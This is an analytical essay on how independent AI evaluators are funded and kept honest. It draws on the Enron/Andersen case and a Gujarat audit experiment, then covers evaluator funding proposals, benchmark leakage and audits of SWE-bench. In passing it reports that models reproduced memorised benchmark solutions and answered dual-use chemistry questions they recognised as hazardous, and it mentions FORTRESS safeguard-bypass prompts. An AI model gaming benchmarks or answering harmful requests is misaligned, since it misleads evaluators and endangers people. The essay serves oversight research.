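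Arthur Andersen, the accountancy firm that audited the American energy company Enron, is the best-known evidence against the usual argument that evaluators will stay independent because their reputation is worth more than any one client. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, including consulting. Together the fees came to less than 1 per cent of Andersen's worldwide revenue. The firm as a whole had far more to lose from a scandal than from losing Enron as a client, but it still approved Enron's accounts. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, thousands of people lost jobs and pensions, and Andersen stopped auditing public companies the following year.

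One likely explanation is that the people who dealt with Enron had different interests from their firm. A partner whose largest client was Enron would bear most of the loss if Enron left, but would share the damage from a ruined reputation with the firm's other partners worldwide. A large consultancy that evaluates AI could have the same problem.

Consulting fees made the problem worse by giving Enron a second way to reward or punish its auditor. Accenture, whose subsidiary Faculty is embedding evaluators at Anthropic, also works with another part of Anthropic to promote business use of Anthropic's AI tools. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) points out that the two companies' press releases did not address the possible conflict of interest. A customer reading the evaluators' reports would want to know how much the other business is worth to Accenture, although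 the arrangement doesn't show that Faculty's evaluators will be lenient with Anthropic.

Compulsory evaluation doesn't remove the conflict either. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to retain licensed independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that check companies' risk management. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that, under this and similar schemes, developers would typically choose and pay the organisations that certify them. IVOs could then compete for clients by being lenient.

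### The levy that followed Enron

Congress responded to Enron and other scandals with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The PCAOB is a private non-profit corporation supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates America's financial markets. It decides which firms may audit public companies, inspects their work, investigates them and can fine them.

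The PCAOB gets most of its money from a compulsory levy called the accounting support fee. Each year it draws up a budget, which the SEC must approve. It then divides most of the cost among public companies in proportion to their stock market value, and charges a share to brokers and dealers. If the companies' part came to $300 million, a company with 1 per cent of the total market value would owe $3 million. It would owe the same whether its auditor praised or criticised its accounts, and it couldn't withhold the fee if it disliked an inspection.

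The levy funds the overseer well but doesn't pay for the audits. Each company still chooses and pays its own auditor, so the auditors' main financial incentive remains. The law does limit the other services an auditor can sell to a company it audits, and it requires the partner in charge to change every five years. Three former SEC chairmen testified in favour of making companies change audit firms regularly, but Congress didn't adopt the idea.

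One advantage of such a levy for AI is that developers could finance an overseer to repeat some of the tests evaluators run, even if developers still hired the evaluators themselves. But this leaves open how much more honest auditors would become if their clients stopped choosing and paying them. A group of economists tested this at factories in India.

### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered factories with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. Factories hired and paid the auditors, who were supposed to visit three times a year, measure water and air pollution, and report to the state regulator. On paper, the scheme had safeguards. Auditors needed technical qualifications and regular recertification, an audit firm could work for a factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator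 could disqualify anyone who filed false reports.

Hardly anyone believed the audit reports. Auditors and factories said a factory could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300. Factories reported paying about $480 on average, while an honest audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly $800. At those prices, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change the system for half the eligible plants in and around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They assigned 233 plants at random to the new arrangements and left 240 under the old ones. The experiment covered the audits of 2009 and 2010, and had four parts:

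- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
- Independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 per cent of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The economists call these visits backchecks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half received about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

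Near the end of the second year, the researchers also ran backchecks at a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors there did not know to expect them, so the researchers could see how inaccurate ordinary audits were. Auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the legal limit for particulates (the soot and dust from boilers), but 59 per cent of the backcheck readings were above it. Auditors put 73 per cent of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, where a reading kept the plant legal without looking suspiciously clean. The backchecks found only 19 per cent in that range.

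Under the old system, auditors reported that about 85 per cent of readings across all the pollutants met the standard, but only about 56 per cent of backcheck readings did. Under the new system, the figures were about 67 and 62 per cent. The gap therefore fell from 29 percentage points to about 5, a reduction of roughly 80 per cent.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at plants where the new rules applied. They told the truth more often when they had less to lose by it. This is the most useful result for anyone designing an evaluation market, because it largely rules out the explanation that the new system attracted more honest people.

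Factories also polluted less. About six months after the last audit visits, an independent survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. The dirtiest plants accounted for almost all of the reduction, which was mostly in water pollution, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punished offenders. It rarely cut off a plant that was slightly over the limit. But it threatened closure or disconnected the electricity or water in over 70 per cent of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, so the dirtiest plants had the most to fear from an honest report.

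The size of the pollution effect is less certain than the change in reporting. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the effect. Capping the most extreme 1 per cent of readings cuts the estimate roughly in half, although the economists give reasons to think those readings were real. They put the scheme's cost at around $1,300 per plant and its benefit at $7,300, but call these numbers far from definitive.

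The experiment also can't show which of the four parts mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Accuracy pay probably had some effect by itself, since reported pollution jumped when it began. The other parts depend on one another. Without backchecks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent the readings. Auditors would still have a reason to be lenient if there were backchecks but no assignment, since lenient auditors would still find clients.

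### How far Gujarat applies to AI

The incentives in Gujarat closely resemble those in the $2 million example. The experiment there is good evidence that changing these incentives can change what auditors report, though its details are harder to copy.

A backcheck works because two competent people who measure the same chimney should get similar numbers, but two competent teams testing the same AI model may get different results. The model's answers vary from run to run, and results depend on the wording of the questions, the tools the model can use and how hard the testers try to make it fail. A second evaluator could check whether the first one ran the trials it reported, and could repeat a standard benchmark. But if a red team finds a rare and dangerous failure that the second team misses, a scheme that pays for agreement would penalise the better evaluator. Paying evaluators for accuracy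 would therefore suit repeatable tests better than open-ended searches for weaknesses.

Gujarat had hundreds of plants and 42 audit firms in the first year, so the researchers could assign auditors to plants at random. AI has too few leading developers and evaluators for that, and an evaluator needs weeks to learn how a company's systems work. Duflo and colleagues note that financial auditors also need time to learn a client's books, and suggest assigning them for longer than a year.

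Disqualification is also a weaker threat to an evaluator with few clients. Suppose an evaluator expects to gain $1 million by softening a report, and there is a one in five chance that a backcheck will expose it. The punishment must cost the evaluator at least $5 million to deter it. Losing its licence might cost a large firm with many clients that much, but might not deter a small evaluator with a single large contract and no prospect of another.

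Two features of the experiment would need replacing in AI evaluation. The researchers raised the money in the central pool themselves, so they didn't test whether companies will keep paying into a fund whose auditors expose them. And the plants that cleaned up did so because the regulator could punish them. An honest report on an AI model will change the developer's behaviour only if a regulator, insurer, customer or the developer's own management acts on it.

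### Three proposed replacements

Three recent proposals would take the choice of evaluator away from the developer. Each relies on a different body to make that choice.

| | Pooled industry fund | Federal clearinghouse | Compulsory insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the money comes from | Contributions linked to each company's spending on AI | Fees from companies that opt in | Premiums that every covered developer must pay |
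| Who chooses the evaluator | The fund | The clearinghouse | The insurer, if it doesn't assess the risk itself |
| What the chooser loses if a model causes harm | Mainly reputation | Mainly reputation | Money, up to the limit of the policy |
| How a developer could escape a strict evaluator | Stop contributing | Stay out, or leave | Find a more lenient insurer |

Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie proposed the pooled fund in Tech Policy Press in July 2025. Each leading AI company would pay in perhaps 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. For companies spending $19 billion to $100 billion, that is about $10 million to $50 million each, which Koivula and Tlaie compare with the average audit fee of a large American company. Because the contribution is a percentage, the fund would grow as companies built more data centres.

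The fund would choose and pay the assessors. An independent non-profit would run it, with advice from industry and civil society. The non-profit would also set minimum qualifications for assessors, such as a record in red-teaming and good internal security. Assessors who worked with a single company would have to rotate after a set period. They would also have a protected way to report interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

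The weakness is that the companies could stop paying. Suppose five of them contribute $20 million each, and a company that receives a damning report has a 50 per cent chance of leaving. The fund then expects to lose $10 million. If it spreads the cut evenly, an evaluator with a $2 million contract expects to lose $200,000, a fifth of what it would expect to lose if the company paid it directly. The evaluator is under less pressure, but the fund's manager now has $10 million at stake when choosing evaluators. A manager who wants to keep the contributors happy can appoint people who rarely upset anyone, without interfering with any report.

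Independent management of the fund helps with this, but it can't make a company keep contributing. Contributions fixed several years in advance would work better, and a compulsory levy like the PCAOB's would work better still. But companies could start a voluntary fund without waiting for a legislature. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, provide the initial funding.

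The second design puts a government body between developers and auditors. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit and oversee private auditors and assign them neutrally to audits. Companies that opted in would pay a fee to support the system. The proposal comes close to the Gujarat arrangements, since a developer couldn't shop for a lenient auditor and an auditor wouldn't depend on any one developer. The fees would also help new audit firms enter the market, which matters because neutral assignment requires more than one firm to choose from.

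But joining is voluntary, and the companies that most need an audit may not join. Even in Gujarat, where the law required audits, about 30 per cent of the plants in the study filed no report in each of the two years, some because they had closed or were ineligible. A developer might also join while its results were good and leave before a difficult release.

Supporters of the clearinghouse could reply that if the safest developers joined first, the rest would feel pressure to follow, because customers would begin to wonder about those that stayed out. This works only if customers know which companies have joined and care about it. A legal benefit would attract developers more strongly. Connecticut has a pilot scheme under which certification by an approved IVO would help a company in court without fully protecting it from liability, and a state or Congress could attach a similar benefit to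 audits assigned by the clearinghouse. But attracting a careless developer would take a large benefit, which could leave the developer's victims without compensation.

The Federation of American Scientists wants private auditors to do the technical work because, it argues, recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies more exposed to partisan influence. But the clearinghouse would still decide who audits whom, and a government that favoured a developer might try to influence that decision. Assigning auditors by lot from a published list of qualified candidates would leave officials less room to do so, although they could still decide who is listed.

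With liability insurance, the body that chooses the evaluator has money at risk. An AI Frontiers essay, which the Institute for Law & AI republished in August 2026, proposes that governments require AI developers to carry this insurance. The insurer would assess the developer's risks, or pay someone else to do so, before setting the premium.

Insurers lose money if an evaluator understates risk, so they want an accurate evaluator, while a developer may prefer a flattering one. Suppose a policy covers up to $1 billion of harm, and the true chance of a full claim is 2 per cent a year. The insurer will pay an average of $20 million a year. If a lenient evaluator puts the chance at 1 per cent, the insurer will charge only enough to cover $10 million and lose an average of $10 million a year. The Institute for Law & AI adds that insurers benefit from reducing risks after they sell a policy. Car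 insurers, for example, offer safety training and use devices that monitor how people drive.

Insurers may be poorly equipped to make their customers reduce AI risks. They can't see which models customers use, how they govern them or whether the promised controls exist, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and in that time insurers never developed checks that would have let them reduce customers' risks as well as price them. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have already sought permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. If governments make AI insurance compulsory and nobody will sell it, they must stop development, provide the cover themselves or drop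 the requirement.

Rare disasters also weaken an insurer's incentive to be careful. If the annual risk of a disaster is 2 per cent, an insurer that charges half the right premium has an 82 per cent chance of going ten years without a disaster claim (0.98 to the power of 10), and it can take customers from careful competitors in the meantime. If a disaster does happen and causes $50 billion of harm, an insurer with a $1 billion limit pays only a fiftieth. It will pay for tests that prevent ordinary claims, but has little reason to spend more on preventing a $50 billion disaster than a $1 billion one.

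Making developers insure one another might solve part of this problem. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a system in which AI companies would share financial responsibility for one another's catastrophic failures, and might respond by setting up mutual insurers, as many of the largest American law firms have done. A rival AI company understands the technology better than a conventional insurer and would have good reason to ask hard questions. But it would also learn a lot about its competitors' unreleased models, which could make them reluctant to answer. The mutual would still need some independent evaluators. It would also need a limit on its losses, because a large enough disaster could bankrupt every member.

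The Gujarat results most strongly support a compulsory version of the clearinghouse, with fixed fees, random assignment of evaluators and some repeat tests. Insurance is more useful for everyday commercial harms, where claims are frequent enough to show insurers which evaluators do good work. A voluntary pool would be the quickest of the three to set up, and probably the easiest for the companies to influence.

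### Evaluators that live on donations

None of these schemes yet pays for evaluations of the most advanced models. Some of the best-known evaluators rely on donations instead, so developers do not pay directly for the reports. METR takes no compensation for its risk assessments, and its donation page says it cannot accept gifts made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. METR's *Why donate?* describes independent funding as part of how the organization keeps its research accurate.

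The ban on employees' gifts appears stricter than a rule that METR's founder, Barnes, once described in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*. She wrote that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies if they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. She also admitted that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

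According to NPR, METR has disclosed that the free access it gets from AI companies gives it an incentive to keep relations with them cordial. A developer can do more damage to an evaluator by withdrawing free access than by canceling a contract, because other funders can replace the lost money but not the access. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies have "all the bargaining power".

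The donors are another possible source of bias. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (September 2026), Curi reported that some White House officials and AI executives considered existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. Critics had also singled out people at METR and elsewhere for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose donors have given heavily to AI safety. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also recently moved to METR.

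METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier AI companies and that Christiano joined OpenAI's board after the investigation had finished. That timing answers the charge that he was on the board during the investigation, but readers may still trust the report less because of the relationship. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that former employees of AI companies are well suited to evaluating models.

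In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises the funding and staff ties around the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that had just published a letter calling for "meaningfully independent" evaluators inside AI companies. He describes a recurring pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. For example, the chief executive of Guidelight previously worked for OpenAI and for Longview Philanthropy, a charity connected with effective altruism. METR's former chief operating officer, now on its board, was a founding adviser to Transluce, another evaluator. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluators were environmental groups funded by their investors.

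Bak-Coleman also applies METR's own test for conflicts of interest, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust an assessment materially less. Some people clearly would, but the links he maps are evidence of possible influence, and he doesn't identify a finding that anyone changed because of them. In Gujarat, the economists could compare auditors' readings with independent ones. A similar study of AI evaluators would have to compare reports on the same models by differently funded teams, ideally with the same access.

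Donors could also bias evaluators. A donor with shares in an AI company might prefer reassuring results, which is Bak-Coleman's worry, while one who fears that AI will cause a catastrophe might prefer alarming ones. Suppose a charity gives an evaluator $2 million a year, and is 90 per cent likely to renew the grant after an alarming report but only 70 per cent likely after a reassuring one. A reassuring report then costs the evaluator $400,000 in expected income. This could affect which risks the evaluator studies even if both are honest, because the charity may sincerely think that alarming findings deserve more research.

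Bak-Coleman anticipates the objection that some donors have moved their AI shares into charitable vehicles and some former employees have sold theirs. He answers that public trust depends on the structure rather than on anyone's good intentions. That is a fair reply about whether people will accept a report, but a weaker one about whether the report is true, because a donor who can't profit from a company's success has one less reason to want a favourable finding.

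Leicht observes that the same sources often fund both evaluators and the policy organisations that lobby governments to require evaluations. Opponents can then accuse these organisations of creating work for their allies. His example is Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher who helped draft California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, while he was involved with Gray Swan, a for-profit evaluation company. Hendrycks eventually resolved the conflict, but Leicht thinks the bill had already lost support because of it.

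He proposes separating the two jobs. Evaluators would become more like ordinary businesses, with less attachment to a cause, and governments or civil society groups with no stake in the industry would hire them. This would deal with the lobbying problem without going back to payment by developers, but the government or group would need enough money to be a serious customer. NTIA's *Fund and Facilitate Growth of the Accountability Ecosystem*, a US government report, favours federal support for independent auditors, partly because the people NTIA consulted feared that companies would capture the auditors they hired.

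Changing who pays wouldn't remove evaluators' staff ties to AI companies. A pooled fund, a clearinghouse and an insurer would all recruit from the same small group of specialists, many of whom have worked for an AI company or hope to. Banning such hires entirely would leave evaluators short of people who understand the systems. Barnes already names recruitment as a constraint on METR, because pay at AI companies is rising fast. Narrower rules would be more practical. For example, an evaluator could bar a former OpenAI employee from assessing OpenAI for a few years and require her to sell her shares, but still use her knowledge to test another company's models.

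## Shared tests, tools and results

Whoever funds them, evaluators spend part of the money on software, test questions and findings that other evaluators could also use. If ten evaluators each write their own program for running tests, they mostly duplicate one another's work. Sharing one program would save them money and do no harm. But if all ten share one set of secret questions, the questions are more likely to leak, and if developers train on them, none of the ten will have a working test. Sharing a report on how a model fails helps most readers, but it also helps anyone who wants to make the model fail.

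### Software and proofs that anyone can use

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) released its testing software, Inspect, as open source in May 2024. According to the software's online guide, *Inspect*, a test has three main components: a dataset of questions and target answers, a "solver" that sets out how the model attempts them, and a "scorer" that marks the result. Because these are separate, an evaluator can write a test of hiring decisions once and run it on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google by changing one name in a command. Inspect also saves a log of every run, so a colleague can check what happened.

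The MIT licence recorded in the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI)'s *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026) lets anyone use, change or sell the software. Other organisations have built on it, and the institute's list of extensions includes Anthropic's Petri, a framework for testing hypotheses about a model's alignment, and Docent, a tool from the evaluator Transluce for searching records of what AI agents did. UK AISI benefits too, because outside users report bugs that its own staff would otherwise have to find.

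The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has since published other tools. One of them, optstop, keeps running a test where the results are still uncertain and stops where the estimate is precise enough, according to the institute. An evaluator who would otherwise run 30,000 trials may save a lot of computing time. In June 2026 UK AISI added a guide to its working methods, announced in *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*.

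If two laboratories test a model with the same faulty program, they may both get the same wrong answer. Shared tools are therefore safer when some evaluators still check important results with different software.

Libraries of machine-checked proofs also gain from publication. An engineer writes a proof in a formal language and a small program checks each step, so readers don't have to trust the engineer. Suppose the proof shows that a piece of encryption code never reads memory it shouldn't. Publishing the proof doesn't make the code less safe. Other engineers can use it as a step in a longer proof, and one of them may notice that the specification left out an important case.

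A proof becomes a poor test of AI models once it is public. Galois, a formal verification company, argues in *Formal Verification Benchmarks Are the Key to Ironclad Software Infrastructure* that models have been trained on so many published proofs that evaluators need unseen tasks to distinguish reasoning from recall. Galois runs two benchmark projects, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the reasoning is sound. People who want correct software need a large public library of proofs, but some proofs have to be kept out of it to test whether models can write them.

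### Who looks after free software

Inspect Evals, a collection of ready-made tests that run on Inspect, shows how much work it takes to maintain an open tool. UK AISI, the Vector Institute and the non-profit Arcadia Impact launched it in November 2024. By September 2025 it contained more than 90 tests, and its users included UK AISI, CAISSI and METR.

Arcadia Impact maintained the collection under contract to UK AISI. In its appeal for donations, Manifund's *Inspect Evals*, it said it had asked for funding for three full-time posts but received £53,000 for three months, enough for 1.2 posts. It estimated that answering most bug reports and code submissions on time would take at least 68 hours of engineers' work, and it expected to have fewer than 45.

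The shortage was already causing problems for users. Some didn't trust the tests and repeated the quality checks themselves. Some tests stopped working when the software they relied on changed, or started working differently without anyone noticing. Suppose eight organisations each spend £20,000 repeating checks that a maintainer could do once for £40,000. Together they spend £120,000 more than necessary, but none would save enough to pay the maintainer alone.

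Donors provided the $50,000 Arcadia Impact had asked for. One of them, Marius Hobbhahn, wrote that a large funder should be giving the project hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars. Earlier that year, when the collection was eight months old, its maintainers had described the difficulties in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository* (2025).

In May 2026 Inspect Evals stopped accepting code for new tests. According to its *About the Register*, keeping so many tests compatible and up to standard in one package was "not sustainable". Authors now keep new tests in their own repositories, and Inspect Evals lists them. The non-profit Generality Labs, which now maintains the collection, accepts code only from contributors it has already approved, according to *inspect-evals 0.30.0*. The tests are still free to use, but users have to rely more on each author to keep a test working.

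### How a test question wears out

A test question can lose its value even if its code works perfectly. In Esposito and Zhang's formula, *d* = φ(θ − *c*) × (1 − *z*), *d* is how well a question separates the leading models, θ is the question's difficulty, *c* is the models' capability and *z* is the question's exposure. The formula doesn't specify the exact shape of φ. For example, suppose φ is the bell-shaped curve e^(−x²/2), where *x* is the gap between difficulty and capability, so that φ equals 1 when there is no gap.

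This example uses an invented question with a difficulty of 6. The best models start at 5 on the same scale and improve by one point a year. The last column shows what happens if the question leaks at the start of the second year, raising its exposure from 0 to 0.7.

| Year | Capability (*c*) | Power if the question stays secret | Power if it leaks in year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
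| 2 | 6 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.61 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.14 | 0.04 |

In year 1 the question is slightly too hard, and most leading models fail it. It is most informative in year 2. By year 4 almost all of them answer it correctly, so it is little help in identifying the best one, even though nobody has leaked it.

The leak does most damage when the question is best at telling models apart. Over the four years, the secret question provides 2.35 units of discriminating power and the leaked one 1.13, so the leak removes about half. A leak at the start of year 4 would remove only 4 per cent. This suggests that custodians should publish old questions once most good models can answer them. Outsiders can then check the quality of the test, and the test loses very little discriminating power.

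A benchmark's validity, *B*, is the weighted sum of the power of all its questions. Esposito and Zhang then break a model's score, *s*, into three parts:

*s* = *q* + ξ + ε/*B*

Here *q* is the model's true quality, ξ is systematic bias and ε is random error. Halving the benchmark's validity doubles the random part of the error, so a two-point lead that was meaningful before may be indistinguishable from noise.

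The bias term matters when only one developer has seen the questions. Suppose two equally good models would each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, but one has trained on 30 of them and gets all 30 right. It scores 30 plus 60 per cent of the remaining 70, or 72. The leaked questions clearly separate the two models even though they are equally good. The formula for *d* doesn't capture this effect, because in that formula exposure can only weaken a question. A leak to one company can be worse than a leak to everyone, because readers of the league table have no reason to suspect a problem.

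Some evidence supports the general pattern. On SuperGLUE, a language test, models overtook human performance within eighteen months of its release. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of each question from the pattern of answers. They found that many biology tasks no longer provide useful information about leading models, but that a set of difficult ones still does. This evidence fits the part of the formula about capability, but it doesn't show how much leaks matter or whether φ has the shape used here.

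### Why replacements cost more

The difficulty of a replacement question has to match the ability of the best models, at least roughly, so new questions must get harder as models improve. Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of a question rises faster and faster with its difficulty, because few people can write hard ones. The writer needs deep knowledge of a field, judgement that nobody can reduce to a set of rules, and an understanding of how AI models tend to fail, so that a model can't succeed by imitation. It may also take several experts to agree on the right answer. Ten thousand ordinary question-writers would mostly produce easy and medium questions, which no longer separate the leading models.

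Suppose each extra level of difficulty doubles the cost of a question, so that a question costs £1,000 at level 6 and £4,000 at level 8. A benchmark of 200 level 6 questions that last three years costs about £67,000 a year to renew. If faster progress means that level 8 questions last only a year, renewal at that level costs £800,000 a year, or twelve times as much. Benchmarks therefore need regular funding rather than a single donation, and the rising cost of renewal widens the gap between what private producers will spend and what society needs.

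Esposito and Zhang's evidence on cost is pay data from micro1, the commercial recruitment platform. Experts earned on average about 15 to 25 per cent more than in their main jobs, with premiums of 35 to 50 per cent for the hardest tasks and scarcest credentials and close to zero for routine work. The tasks included training as well as evaluation, and pay at a company that supplies expert labour may not be typical of universities or government laboratories. The data compare easy and hard tasks within one market, so they can't show how the price of a useful question changes as models improve.

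AI could also make it cheaper to check test questions. OpenAI now uses its own models to look for faults in them, which it says was until recently costly or impractical on a large scale. However, a model may not be much help in writing questions that it can't answer itself.

### Two audits of coding tests

The most detailed evidence of the harm from neglecting shared tests comes from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of software engineering. In each task, a model receives a real problem report from one of 12 open-source Python projects and changes the code to fix the problem. Hidden tests written by the project's developers then check whether the change works.

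In 2024, OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench, three to each problem, and kept the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified. But in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), it reported that many of those 500 were still faulty and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. In July 2026 it published an audit of SWE-bench Pro, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, and withdrew the recommendation.

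| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Audit published | February 2026 | July 2026 |
| Size | 500 tasks | 731 public tasks |
| Tasks reviewed in depth | 138 that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts | 286 that an automated filter flagged |
| Engineers per task | At least six | Five |
| Share judged faulty | 59.4% of the 138 | 27.4% of all 731 by AI agents with a researcher's final judgement; 34.1% by the engineers |

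The percentages are not comparable, because the first is a share of tasks that a strong model struggled with and the others are shares of the whole public set. The 59.4 per cent amounts to 82 tasks, or at least 16 per cent of SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI selected tasks that o3 failed, so it could find tests that rejected correct answers but was likely to miss tests that accepted wrong ones.

Most of the faults arose because each project's developers wrote the hidden tests to check their own solution, and other good solutions may fail them. In one case the tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that did not appear in the task description. A model that solved the problem with a function of any other name would fail.

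OpenAI also found contamination. It had GPT-5 question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the tasks for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced details of some tasks or their official solutions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the wording of a task's description and the exact fix when given only the task's identification number. The results show that the models had been trained on some of the material, but OpenAI's test did not measure how much this raised their overall scores.

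SWE-bench Pro also had faults, including some tests that covered so little of the task description that incomplete work could pass. The best model's pass rate had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months, leaving about 144 tasks failed at the higher rate. The engineers judged 249 tasks faulty, so the model must have passed at least 105 of them. A high score on a faulty test may reflect lenient marking, memorised answers or a lucky guess about a hidden requirement. Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

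Outsiders had noticed the problems months before OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. The day after OpenAI made the recommendation, an article on the forum LessWrong, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, reported an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks. In one of them, the hidden tests required the model to reproduce a bug. The audit relied partly on analysis by Claude, so it was less thorough than OpenAI's. A commenter who had checked the full set estimated that 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks were unsolvable, and had told the benchmark's maintainers but received no reply.

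OpenAI ran both of its audits, apparently at its own expense. Including the original selection in 2024, engineers carried out more than 7,300 separate reviews to select and check questions that other people had supplied free. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing results that competitors can use, but it also sells models that these benchmarks rank, and it chose which benchmarks to investigate and when. A developer has more reason to check a test that underrates its model than one that overrates it. An independent fund for auditing popular benchmarks would reduce this bias, and the LessWrong audit suggests that even a small fund could have exposed serious faults within days.

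Evaluators can also repair a benchmark themselves, but different versions may then share the same name. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* rates the benchmark "Flawed" and uses 484 of its 500 tasks, so an Epoch AI score and a developer's score may come from slightly different tests.

### Secret questions and public procedures

Besides keeping live questions secret, Esposito and Zhang would have evaluators publish who governs a test, how they choose question-writers, how they check for contamination and when they retire old questions. They describe the change in a benchmark's validity from one period to the next as

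*B* next period = (1 − δ) × *B* now + *A*

where δ is the share of validity that the benchmark loses and *A* is what new questions add. If it loses 20 per cent a year and gains 20 units, its validity settles at 100, because the losses and gains are then equal. If publishing the questions raises the loss to 50 per cent, validity falls to 40. But secrecy alone isn't enough. If nobody can hold the custodian to account and it adds only 10 units a year, validity settles at 50 even though the loss is still 20 per cent.

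The figures are invented, and Esposito and Zhang assume the direction of each effect rather than measuring it. They also leave out an important benefit of publishing questions: outsiders can find the faults. The LessWrong audit of SWE-bench Pro was possible only because the tasks were public. If a third of the questions in a secret test were faulty, its scores might look just as precise, and nobody outside would know about the faults.

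A custodian can get some of this benefit by publishing part of a test. FORTRESS, a Scale AI benchmark, contains over 1,010 prompts that try to get past models' safeguards, and 500 of them are public. Outsiders can inspect the public half for poor questions. If the two halves are equally difficult and a model does much better on the public one, its developer has probably trained it on those prompts or very similar ones. If experts wrote both halves in the same way, the public half is a reasonable sample of the secret half, though it can't reveal every fault there.

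### Who keeps the secrets

DualChem, a chemistry benchmark released in October 2026, is a test of this compromise. Scale AI developed it with CAISSI under a research agreement from February 2025. Its 600 questions cover "dual-use" chemistry, knowledge that could help someone make a useful product or a harmful one. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. The questions are secret because, according to Scale, models adapt to tests that circulate widely.

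Scale tested about 30 advanced models. They were typically correct about half the time, and the best reached roughly 67 per cent, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Models often identified that a question could have harmful uses and answered it anyway. Scale's researchers expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such relationship.

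These are useful findings if the questions are good. But an outsider can't tell whether a top score of 67 per cent means that models don't know enough chemistry or that some of the official answers are wrong. The software engineers who first reviewed SWE-bench Verified were also experts, and they missed dozens of faults.

Scale has a commercial interest in the benchmark's reputation. Its head of policy told FedScoop that the company could easily build similar tests "across any domains" the government cares about. Meta, which develops its own AI models, bought a 49 per cent stake in Scale in 2025. Meta's competitors could reasonably ask who has seen the questions, though the stake doesn't show that anyone at Meta has. Testing a model that runs on its developer's servers also sends the questions there, so each test run could leak them. The custodian has to prevent the developer from keeping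 the questions, or at least get it to promise not to.

A developer is even less credible as the keeper of a test that ranks its own products. OpenAI made MedChemBench, a set of 99 medicinal chemistry problems, and used it to compare eleven of its own models. The best scored 84.5 per cent, according to *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?*. OpenAI drew the problems from 117 published papers and patents, which is cheaper than commissioning original research, but it admits that its models may have already seen this material, according to Infobae's *OpenAI creó una prueba para medir si la IA puede razonar como* (2026). This may not matter much to a company that wants to improve its models, but a hospital or regulator comparing suppliers would need stronger evidence.

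A government laboratory has no models to sell and can punish staff who leak test questions, but ministers may have a stake in the results. A charity or university is more independent of both government and AI companies, but may struggle to keep the questions secret from a well-funded company or a foreign intelligence service. No type of institution is clearly best, so the checks on the institution holding the questions matter more than its legal form.

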